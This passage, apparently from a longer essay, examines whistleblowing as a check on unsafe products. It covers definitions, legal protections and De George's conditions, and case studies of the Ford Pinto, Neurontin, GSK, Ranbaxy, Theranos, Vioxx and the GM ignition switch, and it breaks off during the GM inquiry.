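# Whistleblowing inside technology companies as a check on unsafe products: historical cases and lessons for AI

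## What whistleblowing is and how a warning travels

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. In a technology company, the whistleblower may be an engineer, a laboratory scientist or a manager, and the danger is often the product itself, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in a crash, a blood test that gives false results, or an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. People who work on the product often learn of the danger before regulators, customers or the press do, so their warnings can be a check on unsafe products, particularly where outside supervision is weak or slow.

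Outsiders often cannot find out for themselves that a product is harmful. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a legal complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The lawyers struggled to find plaintiffs because, as one of them said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Outsiders face the same problem with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* imagines a company that releases a model even though internal tests show it can effectively help someone make bioweapons. The testers and their managers may be the only people who know about the danger.

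Those same people depend on the company. Most American employees work "at will", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason not specifically forbidden. Former managers give references, and news spreads in a small industry. Contracts also restrict what staff may say. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids current or former workers to criticise the company at all. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers*, a campaign document, says that trade secrecy law and intimidating lawsuits also keep the public ignorant of what technology companies do.

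### Whistleblowing, dissent, leaking and resignation

Researchers have widely adopted the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* in 1985. They defined whistleblowing as disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers in this sense lack the authority to stop the practice directly, which excludes a chief executive who halts a dangerous sale. The definition does cover an internal auditor whose job is to report wrongdoing. Motive is not part of the definition, so a resentful employee with accurate test data is still a whistleblower, although companies often respond to such people by pointing to their resentment.

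Scholars have disagreed about whether whistleblowing includes warnings given inside an organisation. Some reserve the word for people who go outside it, while Near and Miceli include internal warnings. Their definition is more useful for product safety because managers can fix the product if they listen, and their failure to listen is often why someone later calls a regulator.

Ordinary dissent is disagreement with a decision that the organisation had a right to make. An engineer who would have picked a different battery supplier is dissenting, while one whose tests show that the chosen battery catches fire, and who reports that managers are hiding the results, is blowing the whistle. American law makes a similar distinction. According to the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, federal employees get no protection for a mere difference of opinion over policy,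 but may get it for reporting specific dangers that they reasonably believe the policy will cause. The two are easy to confuse in engineering, because a dispute over how much risk is acceptable can look like either.

Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, for any purpose. An employee who sends a rival the design of an unreleased chip has leaked but has not blown the whistle, because the disclosure isn't a warning. Many disclosures are both leaks and whistleblowing, and Delmas (2015) includes unauthorised acquisition in its definition of government whistleblowing. But much whistleblowing involves no leak. A worker who takes a safety concern to the company's own board, for example, reveals no company secrets.

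Resigning in protest is different from whistleblowing. The usual terms for the distinction come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to repair it by complaining and proposing changes, which he called voice. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. An engineer who resigns quietly over a defect avoids taking part, but the defect remains and the company loses someone who might have pressed for a repair. People can also combine exit and voice by resigning and then explaining why in public. A non-disparagement agreement blocks this by requiring the departing worker to stay silent.

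### The chain from danger to repair

A warning protects the public only if a whole series of things goes right. The cases that follow, from drugs to AI systems, are easiest to compare if one asks how far along this chain each warning got:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person judges it serious.
3. That person reports it.
4. The recipient believes the report.
5. The recipient has the power to act.
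6. The product changes.

The chain adapts Near and Miceli's model of four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is wrongful and then whether to report it, and the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the reporter. The chain separates belief, power and change to distinguish a regulator who dismisses a tip from one who believes it but has no authority over the product. It leaves out punishment because a company can repair a product and still fire the person who complained about it. Punishment matters mostly for the next warning, since colleagues see how the reporter was treated.

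Most dangers may go unrepaired even if each step usually succeeds. If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about a quarter of dangers would end in a repair (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Real steps are not independent. Strong evidence, for example, helps at several of them. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers were more likely to report wrongdoing when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious. Convincing evidence presumably also makes a report easier to believe.

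The later steps also affect the earlier ones, because people consider whether a report will change anything before they make it. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named the chance of having an effect as one of their two most important considerations in reporting, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. These are stated motives, and people may prefer to say they care about results than admit they are afraid. Still, *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide from the government watchdog group POGO, also names futility and fear of reprisal as the main reasons people in every sector stay silent. Staff who have seen managers ignore earlier reports have good reason not to write another, even if nobody would punish them for it.

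A warning can fail even after it reaches people with the power to object, as happened with the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket manufacturer Thiokol, saw the danger to the astronauts and warned managers before the launch. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. More encouragement to speak would not have helped in this case, because Boisjoly had already spoken. Famous cases are a biased sample, however. Studying only cases where someone spoke up selects on the outcome and hides how often people stayed silent or were ignored without outsiders learning of it.

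### Reports, retaliation and the law

An internal report is a warning made inside the organisation, to a manager, compliance office, hotline or board. Boisjoly's warnings before the launch were internal. An external report goes to a regulator, legislature, court, journalist or the public. Tyler Shultz made one when he told a state regulator that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products. Many whistleblowers make both kinds of report, usually starting with an internal one. A reporting channel is a set route for warnings, with a named recipient and rules for handling them. US agencies' hotlines to their inspectors general are one example. An open-door policy without such rules is not a reporting channel.

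Retaliation is harming a worker for making a report. It ranges from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal and lawsuits, and it can be hard to prove because employers also exclude, criticise and dismiss people for ordinary reasons. Thiokol colleagues treated Boisjoly as a traitor, according to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, and the company eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly about its part in the Challenger disaster.

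Laws against retaliation, which Congress has mostly passed one industry at a time, do not cover every warning. A protected disclosure is a report that is unlawful to punish because its content, recipient and maker meet a law's conditions. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects a railway worker who reports a breach of federal safety rules to the authorities. A retaliation claim can fail if the report misses one condition. In a case decided by the Department of Energy (2020), a contractor's employee lost an appeal under the department's protection programme because his reports did not count as protected disclosures.

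Most such laws require only a reasonable belief, so they protect a reporter who turns out to be wrong if the belief was honest and had grounds. For example, a tester who reports a failing brake controller keeps the protection even if the logs behind the report later prove to come from a faulty sensor, but not if the tester invented them. The laws differ in what the belief must be about. Federal employees may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety", and Illinois has a similar rule for all employees. California's general whistleblower statute, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, covers only violations of law. An engineer there who reports a danger that no rule forbids needs another statute to rely on, and new technologies produce many such dangers.

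Some laws also pay for information. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. For example, a laboratory technician could bring one under the False Claims Act after learning that their employer bills Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, for tests that do not work. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* attributes nearly $53 billion, or about 70% of the civil money that the United States recovered in fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, to whistleblowers' tips. Under a reward programme, the whistleblower does not have to sue, and an agency pays them a percentage of the penalties that their tip led to. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, pays between 10% and 30%, so a tip that a carmaker lied to investors about a defect could earn $5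 million to $15 million if the penalty were $50 million. Someone who reports a dangerous product may receive nothing from either scheme if the company defrauded neither the government nor investors.

### De George's conditions and the Ford Pinto

Legal protection does not settle whether an employee ought to speak up. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could rupture it.

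The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that Ford's calculation, which compared burn deaths at $200,000 each with a repair at $11 per car, concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across American cars and light trucks generally. In the popular version of the story, which Gavin retells, Ford calculated that deaths from rear-end collisions in the Pinto would cost it less than the repair. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer, told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the 1977 magazine article that made the car notorious, though lawyers suing Ford had also supplied material. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation that summer. In 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars and fit them with a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield for the fuel tank. Indiana then prosecuted the company over the deaths of three women. Epstein describes the indictment as accusing Ford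 of recklessly designing and building the car. A jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

De George disagreed with the many people who concluded that Ford's engineers should have been heroes. In his view, deciding how much risk is acceptable is not usually an engineer's job. Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces the rule of thumb he proposed. Engineers and other workers may go public about a product's safety if the harm it will do is serious and considerable, if they have told their superiors, and if, getting no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong, and if there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

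The first group of conditions rests on the assumption that employees owe their firm some loyalty, which only a greater harm can outweigh. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they see employment as just an exchange of labour for money. The two extra conditions reflect what whistleblowers suffer. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing, which so often ends in dismissal or worse, can be a duty to the public or goes beyond the call of duty.

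The main objection is that De George asks employees for too much proof. The Pinto case shows how hard that proof would have been to gather. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) collects the figures, largely from Schwartz. The Pinto failed rear-end crash tests that a rival, the Chevrolet Vega, passed. Yet the two cars had the same rate of fatal accidents involving fire, and the Pinto's rate of 7.0 a year per million cars was slightly below the 7.3 for small cars as a group. A Ford analysis for 1975 to 1980 did put the Pinto's death rate in rear-end fires about 22% above that of comparable cars. Even this comparison is shaky, since the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no tank at the back, and some of the Pintos already had the improved design. An engineer in 1971 had the crash tests but none of the accident statistics, and so had good reason to worry but could not have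 met De George's standard of proof.

Employees usually don't hold the documents either. The company does, and copying them may breach a contract. Strong evidence that publicity will work is even harder to get, because employees would have to predict how journalists, regulators and executives will behave. Later versions relax the wording. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course for engineers, requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will "(probably)" prevent the harm at reasonable cost, and allows people to skip internal steps that would be too dangerous to themselves or others.

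Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, went further and argued that the theory does not fit actual whistleblowers. They suffer serious personal harm, often fail to prevent anything, and sometimes speak only after the harm is done, as Boisjoly did when he testified about Challenger after the explosion. Davis based the duty to speak on complicity rather than prevention. In his account, employees must speak when they believe that the firm is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. They no longer need to predict whether speaking will succeed. But the account leaves out people who have already left the company, which is a serious gap because leaving often frees people to talk. Defenders of De George reply that he meant to describe when whistleblowing is clearly justified, and never claimed that every justified case must meet all his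 conditions.

The objection about proof is strongest when the report goes to a regulator. De George wrote about going public, where a false alarm can do a company lasting damage. A mistaken report does much less harm when it goes confidentially to an agency that can demand documents and run its own tests, and the agency can gather the proof that the employee lacks. For such reports, reasonable belief seems a better threshold than proof that would convince an impartial observer, provided that an agency with those powers exists.

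## Court files: drugs and medical tests

Agencies with those powers do exist for drugs and medical tests. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and inspects the factories that make them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance programmes, also oversees the laboratories that test patients' blood. Insiders have often taken evidence to these agencies or to court. Their complaints, the settlements and some sworn testimony record what they saw, whom they told and how long the danger lasted afterwards.

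### David Franklin and Neurontin

David Franklin, a biologist, left a research post at Harvard Medical School in 1996 to join Parke-Davis, a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert. He became a medical liaison, a scientist who answers doctors' technical questions about a drug, in his case Neurontin. The FDA had approved Neurontin only for treating epileptic seizures in patients already taking another medicine. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing, but the manufacturer may not promote it for those uses.

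Franklin said his real job was to promote Neurontin for off-label uses. In *U.S. ex rel. Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts summarised his allegations that the company told liaisons to exaggerate the evidence for these uses, to pose as researchers, and to recommend up to 4,800 milligrams a day when the FDA had approved no more than 1,800. Prosecutors later supported the core of this account. In the Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States*, they quoted a manager's recorded telephone message to all the liaisons in the northeast: "we want to sell Neurontin on pain". For some of these uses, the main danger was that the drug would not work. The company promoted it for bipolar disorder even though a study had found that a placebo did as well or better, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to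 Pay $430 Million* (2004).

Franklin first went to his superiors, who put him off. *Neurontin and Off-Label Marketing* (Krautkramer, 2006) recounts that he showed his boss an article about a child with attention deficit disorder whose behaviour had worsened on the drug. By Franklin's account, the boss laughed and said the doctor should not have been using it off-label anyway. *Whistleblower's lawsuit could shake up the drug industry* (Emery, 2003) reports Franklin's allegation that a medical director at Parke-Davis called the company's conduct "brazenly criminal". If so, at least one senior colleague recognised the wrongdoing and kept working.

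Franklin stayed for less than five months. He gathered documents and voicemail recordings, took them to lawyers in Boston, and filed a qui tam suit on 13 August 1996. Courts keep such complaints secret, or "under seal", while the government investigates and decides whether to join. Franklin's stayed under seal until 21 December 1999, so for 40 months doctors prescribing Neurontin could not read his allegations about it. Prosecutors found that the illegal promotion continued until at least April 2000, more than three and a half years after he sued.

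In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to plead guilty and pay $430 million: a criminal fine of $240 million, $152 million for losses to Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, and $38 million for harm to consumers. The Department of Justice put Franklin's share at about $24.64 million, although press reports gave $26.6 million. According to *Employee who lifted the lid on Pfizer's drug marketing scam* (Foley, 2004), he had spent almost four years as a recluse, fearing that his career was over. By 2003 he was working for a medical device company.

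The penalty may have been a weak deterrent. Neurontin's sales in 2003 were $2.3 billion, so the settlement came to about ten weeks of revenue. A court had already convicted Warner-Lambert in November 1995 of fraudulently failing to tell the FDA that some of its drugs had failed stability tests, but the Neurontin campaign, which had begun by June of that year, continued. In the 2004 settlement Pfizer promised to train and audit its sales staff. Five years later it paid $2.3 billion to settle allegations of illegal marketing, then the largest federal settlement for health care fraud, as *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* notes, though some of that marketing may have predated the promise.

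### Cheryl Eckard, Dinesh Thakur and the drug factories

Cheryl Eckard managed quality assurance for the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In 2002 GSK sent her to help fix its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, after the FDA criticised conditions there in a warning letter. Government investigators found that staff had mixed some drugs incorrectly, which made them ineffective, and had put others in the wrong bottles, according to FDAnews' *GSK Makes $750 Million Settlement Over Manufacturing Investigation* (2010). Eckard said in her suit that she warned GSK about the problems and that it fired her instead of dealing with them (WBUR, 2010).

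Eckard filed the suit in 2004. The next year the FDA seized all stocks of two Cidra drugs, the diabetes treatment Avandamet and the antidepressant Paxil CR. *Pharmaceuticals*, by her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, calls this the largest seizure in the agency's history. The FDA also put the plant under a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that required outside supervision. GSK closed the plant in 2009, citing business reasons, and said it had worked hard on the manufacturing problems before then. In October 2010, days before the trial was due to start, GSK agreed to pay $750 million, and a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to charges over adulterated drugs. Eckard received $96 million. "This is not something I ever wanted to do," she told reporters, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline settles bad drug case for $750M*, but she thought patients' safety made it necessary.

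Eckard's part in the repair is uncertain, because the FDA was watching the plant before she arrived and might have seized the drugs without her. Her effect on the penalty is clearer. Jaensch and Fleder (2010), two lawyers who specialise in the FDA's rules, wrote the day after the settlement that there is usually "no news story" when the agency learns of manufacturing violations and discusses them with a company. A dismissed employee's lawsuit can turn the same violations into a case that shakes the whole industry.

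Dinesh Thakur's information was harder for a regulator to get by itself. He was a director at Ranbaxy, India's largest maker of generic drugs, responsible for research information. His lawyers, Stein Mitchell (2013), say that the company falsified data about its drugs and systematically broke manufacturing and laboratory rules. An inspector can see a dirty production line but may have no reason to doubt a falsified test record unless an insider explains how the company produced it.

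Thakur also raised the problems inside the company first. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), he said that its managers knew of the problems and that "when they failed to correct the problems", he felt he had no choice but to alert the authorities. He resigned in 2005, contacted the FDA that year and filed a qui tam suit in 2007. Business Standard reported that the FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the American market in 2008, and that in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and stopped reviewing applications for drugs from one of its plants.

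In May 2013, a Ranbaxy subsidiary ended the criminal case by pleading guilty to seven counts. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (Eban, 2013) lists these as selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, failing to report that drugs did not meet their specifications, and making false statements to the government. The company paid $500 million in all, and Thakur received $48.6 million, eight years after he gave up his job. The civil part of the settlement covered claims on government health programmes up to September 2010. If the government's allegations were right, those programmes were still paying for substandard Ranbaxy drugs five years after Thakur first contacted the FDA.

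### Tyler Shultz, Erika Cheung and Theranos

Theranos promised to run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison* reports that Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory at 22, straight from university, and resigned seven months later. At the 2021 trial of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, Cheung testified that the company's devices kept failing quality checks, in which a technician runs a sample whose correct result is already known. She told the jury that if a device gets that sample wrong, there is little reason to trust it with a patient's blood. She also testified that staff often removed data from the results. BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* reports that Holmes's lawyers replied that the company disclosed these removals and that laboratory administrators, not Holmes, had approved them.

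Cheung's colleague Tyler Shultz took the concerns to Holmes in 2014. Cheung did not, because he was already in touch with Holmes, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. They also spoke to Tyler's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who was on the board. The family connection gave them a hearing that few junior employees can get from a director, but he dismissed what they told him.

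Tyler Shultz then complained to a state regulator, and both he and Cheung talked to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published exposés of the company. Cheung's 2015 letter to CMS prompted a surprise inspection that led Theranos to close its laboratories, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*. The inspectors concluded that the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A new laboratory director, who arrived in March 2016, testified that he voided every test the company had run on its Edison devices in 2014 and 2015. Doctors received corrected reports for an estimated 50,000 to 60,000 results, according to Dark Daily. CMS also banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

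Theranos went after Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung personally. Holmes hired private investigators to follow Shultz, and lawyers tried to intimidate him, Michigan Public (2022) reported. He also fell out with his grandfather. A man waited in a car all day at Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter in which David Boies, one of the country's best-known litigators, accused her of stealing trade secrets, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Neither brought a qui tam suit, so they had no share of a settlement as compensation.

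Holmes's lawyer pointed out at the trial that Cheung had been an entry-level employee who hardly ever spoke to Holmes. This limited how much Cheung could know of Holmes's intentions, but it did not weaken her evidence about the tests, which she had run herself.

### Rules, inspectors and a government that pays

All these insiders had a written standard to cite. Franklin could compare the dose in his instructions with the maximum that the FDA had approved. Eckard and Thakur had the FDA's manufacturing rules, and Cheung had samples with known answers. None of them had to prove that the product had hurt anyone, which would have been very difficult. WBUR reported that no patients were known to have fallen ill because of the defects at Cidra, though such cases would be hard to trace. According to the Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013), it was also not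 known whether Ranbaxy's drugs had harmed anyone. Subsidiaries of both companies still pleaded guilty, because selling an adulterated drug is a crime whether or not it harms a patient. The Pinto's engineers had no equivalent of an approved maximum dose to settle whether the car was acceptable.

The agencies' powers also mattered. The dates show that regulators acted on the products years before the companies settled in court.

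| Insider | Report outside the company | What happened to the product | Settlement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | Suit in 1996 | Illegal promotion lasted until at least 2000 | 2004, $430 million | $24.64 million |
| Eckard | Suit in 2004 | FDA seized two drugs in 2005 | 2010, $750 million | $96 million |
| Thakur | FDA in 2005, suit in 2007 | FDA banned about 30 drugs in 2008 | 2013, $500 million | $48.6 million |
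| Shultz and Cheung | State regulator in 2014, CMS in 2015 | Theranos voided two years of Edison tests in 2016 | No qui tam suit | None |

The FDA could seize GSK's drugs and keep Ranbaxy's out of the country, and CMS could inspect the Theranos laboratory unannounced. In those cases the change came one to three years after the first date in the table. Inspectors had no similar way to detect Parke-Davis's offence, because it consisted largely of conversations in doctors' offices that, by Franklin's account, the company took care not to write down. That may be part of why it lasted so long.

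However, Franklin, Eckard and Thakur could not have sued as they did without a government payer. A qui tam suit requires a false claim for public money, and Franklin's lawyers had to explain how a sales pitch to a doctor amounted to one. Medicaid generally pays only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain reference books list. Those books listed no off-label use of Neurontin, so a pharmacy that billed Medicaid for one was submitting a claim that the programme should not have paid. The company had caused the claim by misleading the doctor. In 2001 the court held that the company's promotion was still linked to the false claims, even though independent doctors wrote the prescriptions and independent pharmacists sent the bills.

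The sums at stake made such cases worth years of a lawyer's time. Franklin estimated that half of Neurontin's sales in 1996 were off-label and that the government paid for half of those. A company that loses under the False Claims Act owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Other employees and their lawyers brought similar cases. *Conflict of Interest Reporting by Authors Involved in Promotion of Off-Label Drug Use*, a study of doctors paid by drug companies, identified 23 federal enforcement actions over off-label marketing between 1996 and 2010, which included 48 whistleblower complaints.

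The Theranos case shows that a warning can lead to a correction without large settlements or awards. Cheung could send her letter to CMS at no cost, and it did not depend on whether the government had paid for any tests. The government's role as a payer therefore explains the large settlements and awards better than it explains the corrections.

### What the files leave out

Companies usually settle these suits, so nobody tests much of what the insiders alleged. In 2001 the court ruled on whether Franklin's suit could go ahead, and for that decision the law required it to assume that his allegations were true. They included the claim that Parke-Davis shredded and falsified documents to deceive the FDA. Pfizer's lawyers told the court that "no evidence supports the allegations that false statements were made". Warner-Lambert's guilty plea did not settle that dispute, because it covered only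 inadequate labelling and the sale of a drug for unapproved uses. Prosecutors also believed that the company had made misleading statements about Neurontin, but they did not charge it with making them, and the two sides still disagreed on this point when the plea went to the judge.

Some people Franklin named also disputed details. In his suit, Franklin cited articles by Gary Mellick, a pain specialist, as part of the scheme and alleged that Parke-Davis had paid Mellick at least $21,000. Mellick told Emery that the payments were for consulting and lectures and came after the article in question, though he thought the company might have overstepped ethical boundaries. Eckard's account of her dismissal never reached a jury either. GSK's subsidiary admitted that it had sold adulterated drugs. That is strong evidence that she was right about the plant, but we can infer little from it about why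 the company dismissed her.

Researchers also see an unrepresentative set of complaints, because they can usually read one only after the government has joined the suit or the company has settled. In the study of paid doctors, 21 of the 23 enforcement actions had ended in settlements by the time the study finished. Weak cases, and good ones that the government declined to pursue, are much harder to find. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, acknowledge a similar bias in their sample, which they drew from lists of well-known whistleblowers. The success of Franklin, Eckard and Thakur therefore cannot be used to estimate the odds facing an employee deciding whether to sue.

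Employees who never reach a regulator appear even less often in the files, but a suit against the drug company Bayer shows how an internal report can disappear. At an ethics training session, an executive had urged staff to bring their concerns directly to him. An employee, Couto, sent in a compliance query and never received an answer, according to *Whistles Blowin' in the Wind*, by his lawyers, Getnick & Getnick. He filed a qui tam suit in early 2000 and resigned. He died of cancer three weeks before the parties reached a settlement in principle, and his share went to his estate. If he had dropped the matter when nobody replied, there would probably be no public record of his query.

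Dangers that cost someone money are also more likely to appear in court files. Most of the civil payment in the Neurontin settlement repaid Medicaid for its losses, and $38 million was for harm to consumers. The criminal case against Holmes, which did not arise from a qui tam suit, followed a similar pattern. In January 2022 the jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients, although it had heard Cheung testify that the tests patients relied on were faulty.

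### Vioxx and the regulator's own scientist

The painkiller Vioxx, made by the American company Merck, did more damage than Neurontin or the drugs from Cidra are known to have done, yet the best-known warning about it came from inside the FDA. David Graham, an associate director in the agency's Office of Drug Safety, led a study of the records of 1.39 million patients, which found that high doses of Vioxx tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reported an accusation by the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that FDA officials had silenced Graham several weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

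A week before the withdrawal, senior FDA staff asked Graham why he was studying the harms of a drug when the agency had no regulatory problem with it, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. *The Lancet* pulled his paper at the last minute after one of his directors made unfounded allegations of scientific misconduct to the editor, though the study appeared later. FDA managers also made anonymous calls to a whistleblower support group to try to discredit him, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

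Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after one of its own trials found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Graham testified to the Senate seven weeks later. His warning had reached people with the power to act, but they either did not believe it or did not want to believe it.

Merck's scientists had seen signs of the danger long before. In 2000 a large company trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research, wrote in an internal e-mail that March that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". Publicly, the company argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. Merck gave the trial's results to the FDA and continued to sell Vioxx, adding the results to the drug's label in 2002 at the agency's direction.

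An employee who disagreed with Merck's naproxen explanation was in a weaker position than Franklin or Thakur. The FDA had approved the drug and already had the main results, so the employee could not point to a false record or an approved limit that Merck had exceeded. The employee could only make a scientific argument about what the results meant, which superiors could treat as ordinary dissent. Some of Merck's staff may have sincerely believed the explanation, while others may have doubted it and been afraid to say so. Lawsuits brought out e-mails from people who discussed the risk, but they don't show what others thought and never wrote down.

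There was fear elsewhere in the industry. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* records a discussion that the journal *PLoS Medicine* held among medical whistleblowers. Graham attended in person and under his own name, while a drug company scientist agreed to take part only anonymously, by speakerphone.

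## Official inquiries: why people stayed silent about cars, aircraft and other machines

An official inquiry after a disaster can find employees who noticed a danger and said nothing, as well as those who complained, because investigators read internal files and interview staff, sometimes under oath. Inquiries followed deaths involving a General Motors ignition switch, the space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX, an Uber self-driving car and the submersible Titan. Fear of punishment kept some employees quiet. Investigators also found four other causes: nobody was clearly responsible for acting, staff had come to treat the danger as normal, managers were in a hurry, and people who received warnings did nothing about them.

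This evidence is biased. Inquiries start from disasters, so they seldom examine warnings that worked. Witnesses who testify that they were afraid, or didn't realise something was dangerous, are also excusing themselves, so their testimony is more convincing when documents from the time support it.

### The GM ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Michigan Public (2014) put the death toll at 19 that September, and GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

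GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, some of them from top executives' hard drives (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He found that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification.

People at GM noticed the stalling early. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* recounts that Joseph Taylor, the Cobalt programme's quality manager, experienced a stall himself while driving, yet he and others considered such stalls a matter of convenience rather than safety. The engineers who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. The warning therefore failed at the second step of the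 chain, because the people who saw the problem did not judge it serious.

Having judged stalling to be only a nuisance, GM could reasonably ask whether a repair was worth the money, and its committees spent 2004 to 2006 doing so. They rejected the possible fixes as too costly, MPR News reported in *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). In June 2005 an internal reviewer, Elizabeth Kiihr, concluded that the issue was a limited concern needing no further scrutiny, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014). *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that one committee brought together engineers from different vehicle systems, partly so that they could recognise when a fault in one part affected another, but none of them connected the switch problem to the airbags.

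The committees also made it hard to tell who was supposed to act. Valukas could not identify any actual decision-maker, and wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility" (quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*). One witness described a "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people, according to GM Authority (2014). GM's accounting also gave employees a reason not to raise problems with shared parts. Staff responsible for one vehicle paid for its repairs, but if they wanted a change that affected other models, they became responsible for those costs too, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*.

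The clearest example of fear involves a December 2005 service bulletin, in which GM advised dealers to have drivers remove extra items from their keychains if the engine cut out. The bulletin did not use the word "stall". One employee told Valukas that this was a "hot" word that GM generally avoided because it raised concerns about safety and suggested a recall. The same employee was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job "for doing just that", according to passages of the report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014).

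*Bloomberg Businessweek* (2014) identified the employee as Steven Oakley and the predecessor as Courtland Kelley, who had worked at GM for more than 30 years. Kelley sued the company in 2003, alleging that it was slow to deal with dangers in its vehicles, and lost. He had hoped to make it easier for colleagues to speak, but Oakley concluded from Kelley's experience that it was safer not to press. Believing that GM had punished Kelley was enough to make Oakley cautious, whether or not it had.

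The effect of Oakley's caution is harder to judge. If he had insisted on the word "stall", someone at GM or a regulator might have opened a safety investigation in 2005. But the engineers above him already knew that the cars stalled, and he is not known to have understood the effect on the airbags any better than they did. The evidence that he was afraid is also a single recollection from years later. Valukas wrote that it was difficult to ascertain whether general "cultural" issues were to blame.

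Other causes matter more after 2007, when a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the switch to the airbags. GM's own investigators took years longer. They were misled because Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer who approved the original switch, had authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number, and later told colleagues that he had changed nothing. By 2011 the company's outside lawyers were warning that it might owe punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem. According to ACC Docket, GM's junior lawyers tended to rely on the normal chain of command unless they were nearly certain of a danger. In 2013 an expert hired by a bereaved family's lawyer took two switches apart and saw that they were different, but GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

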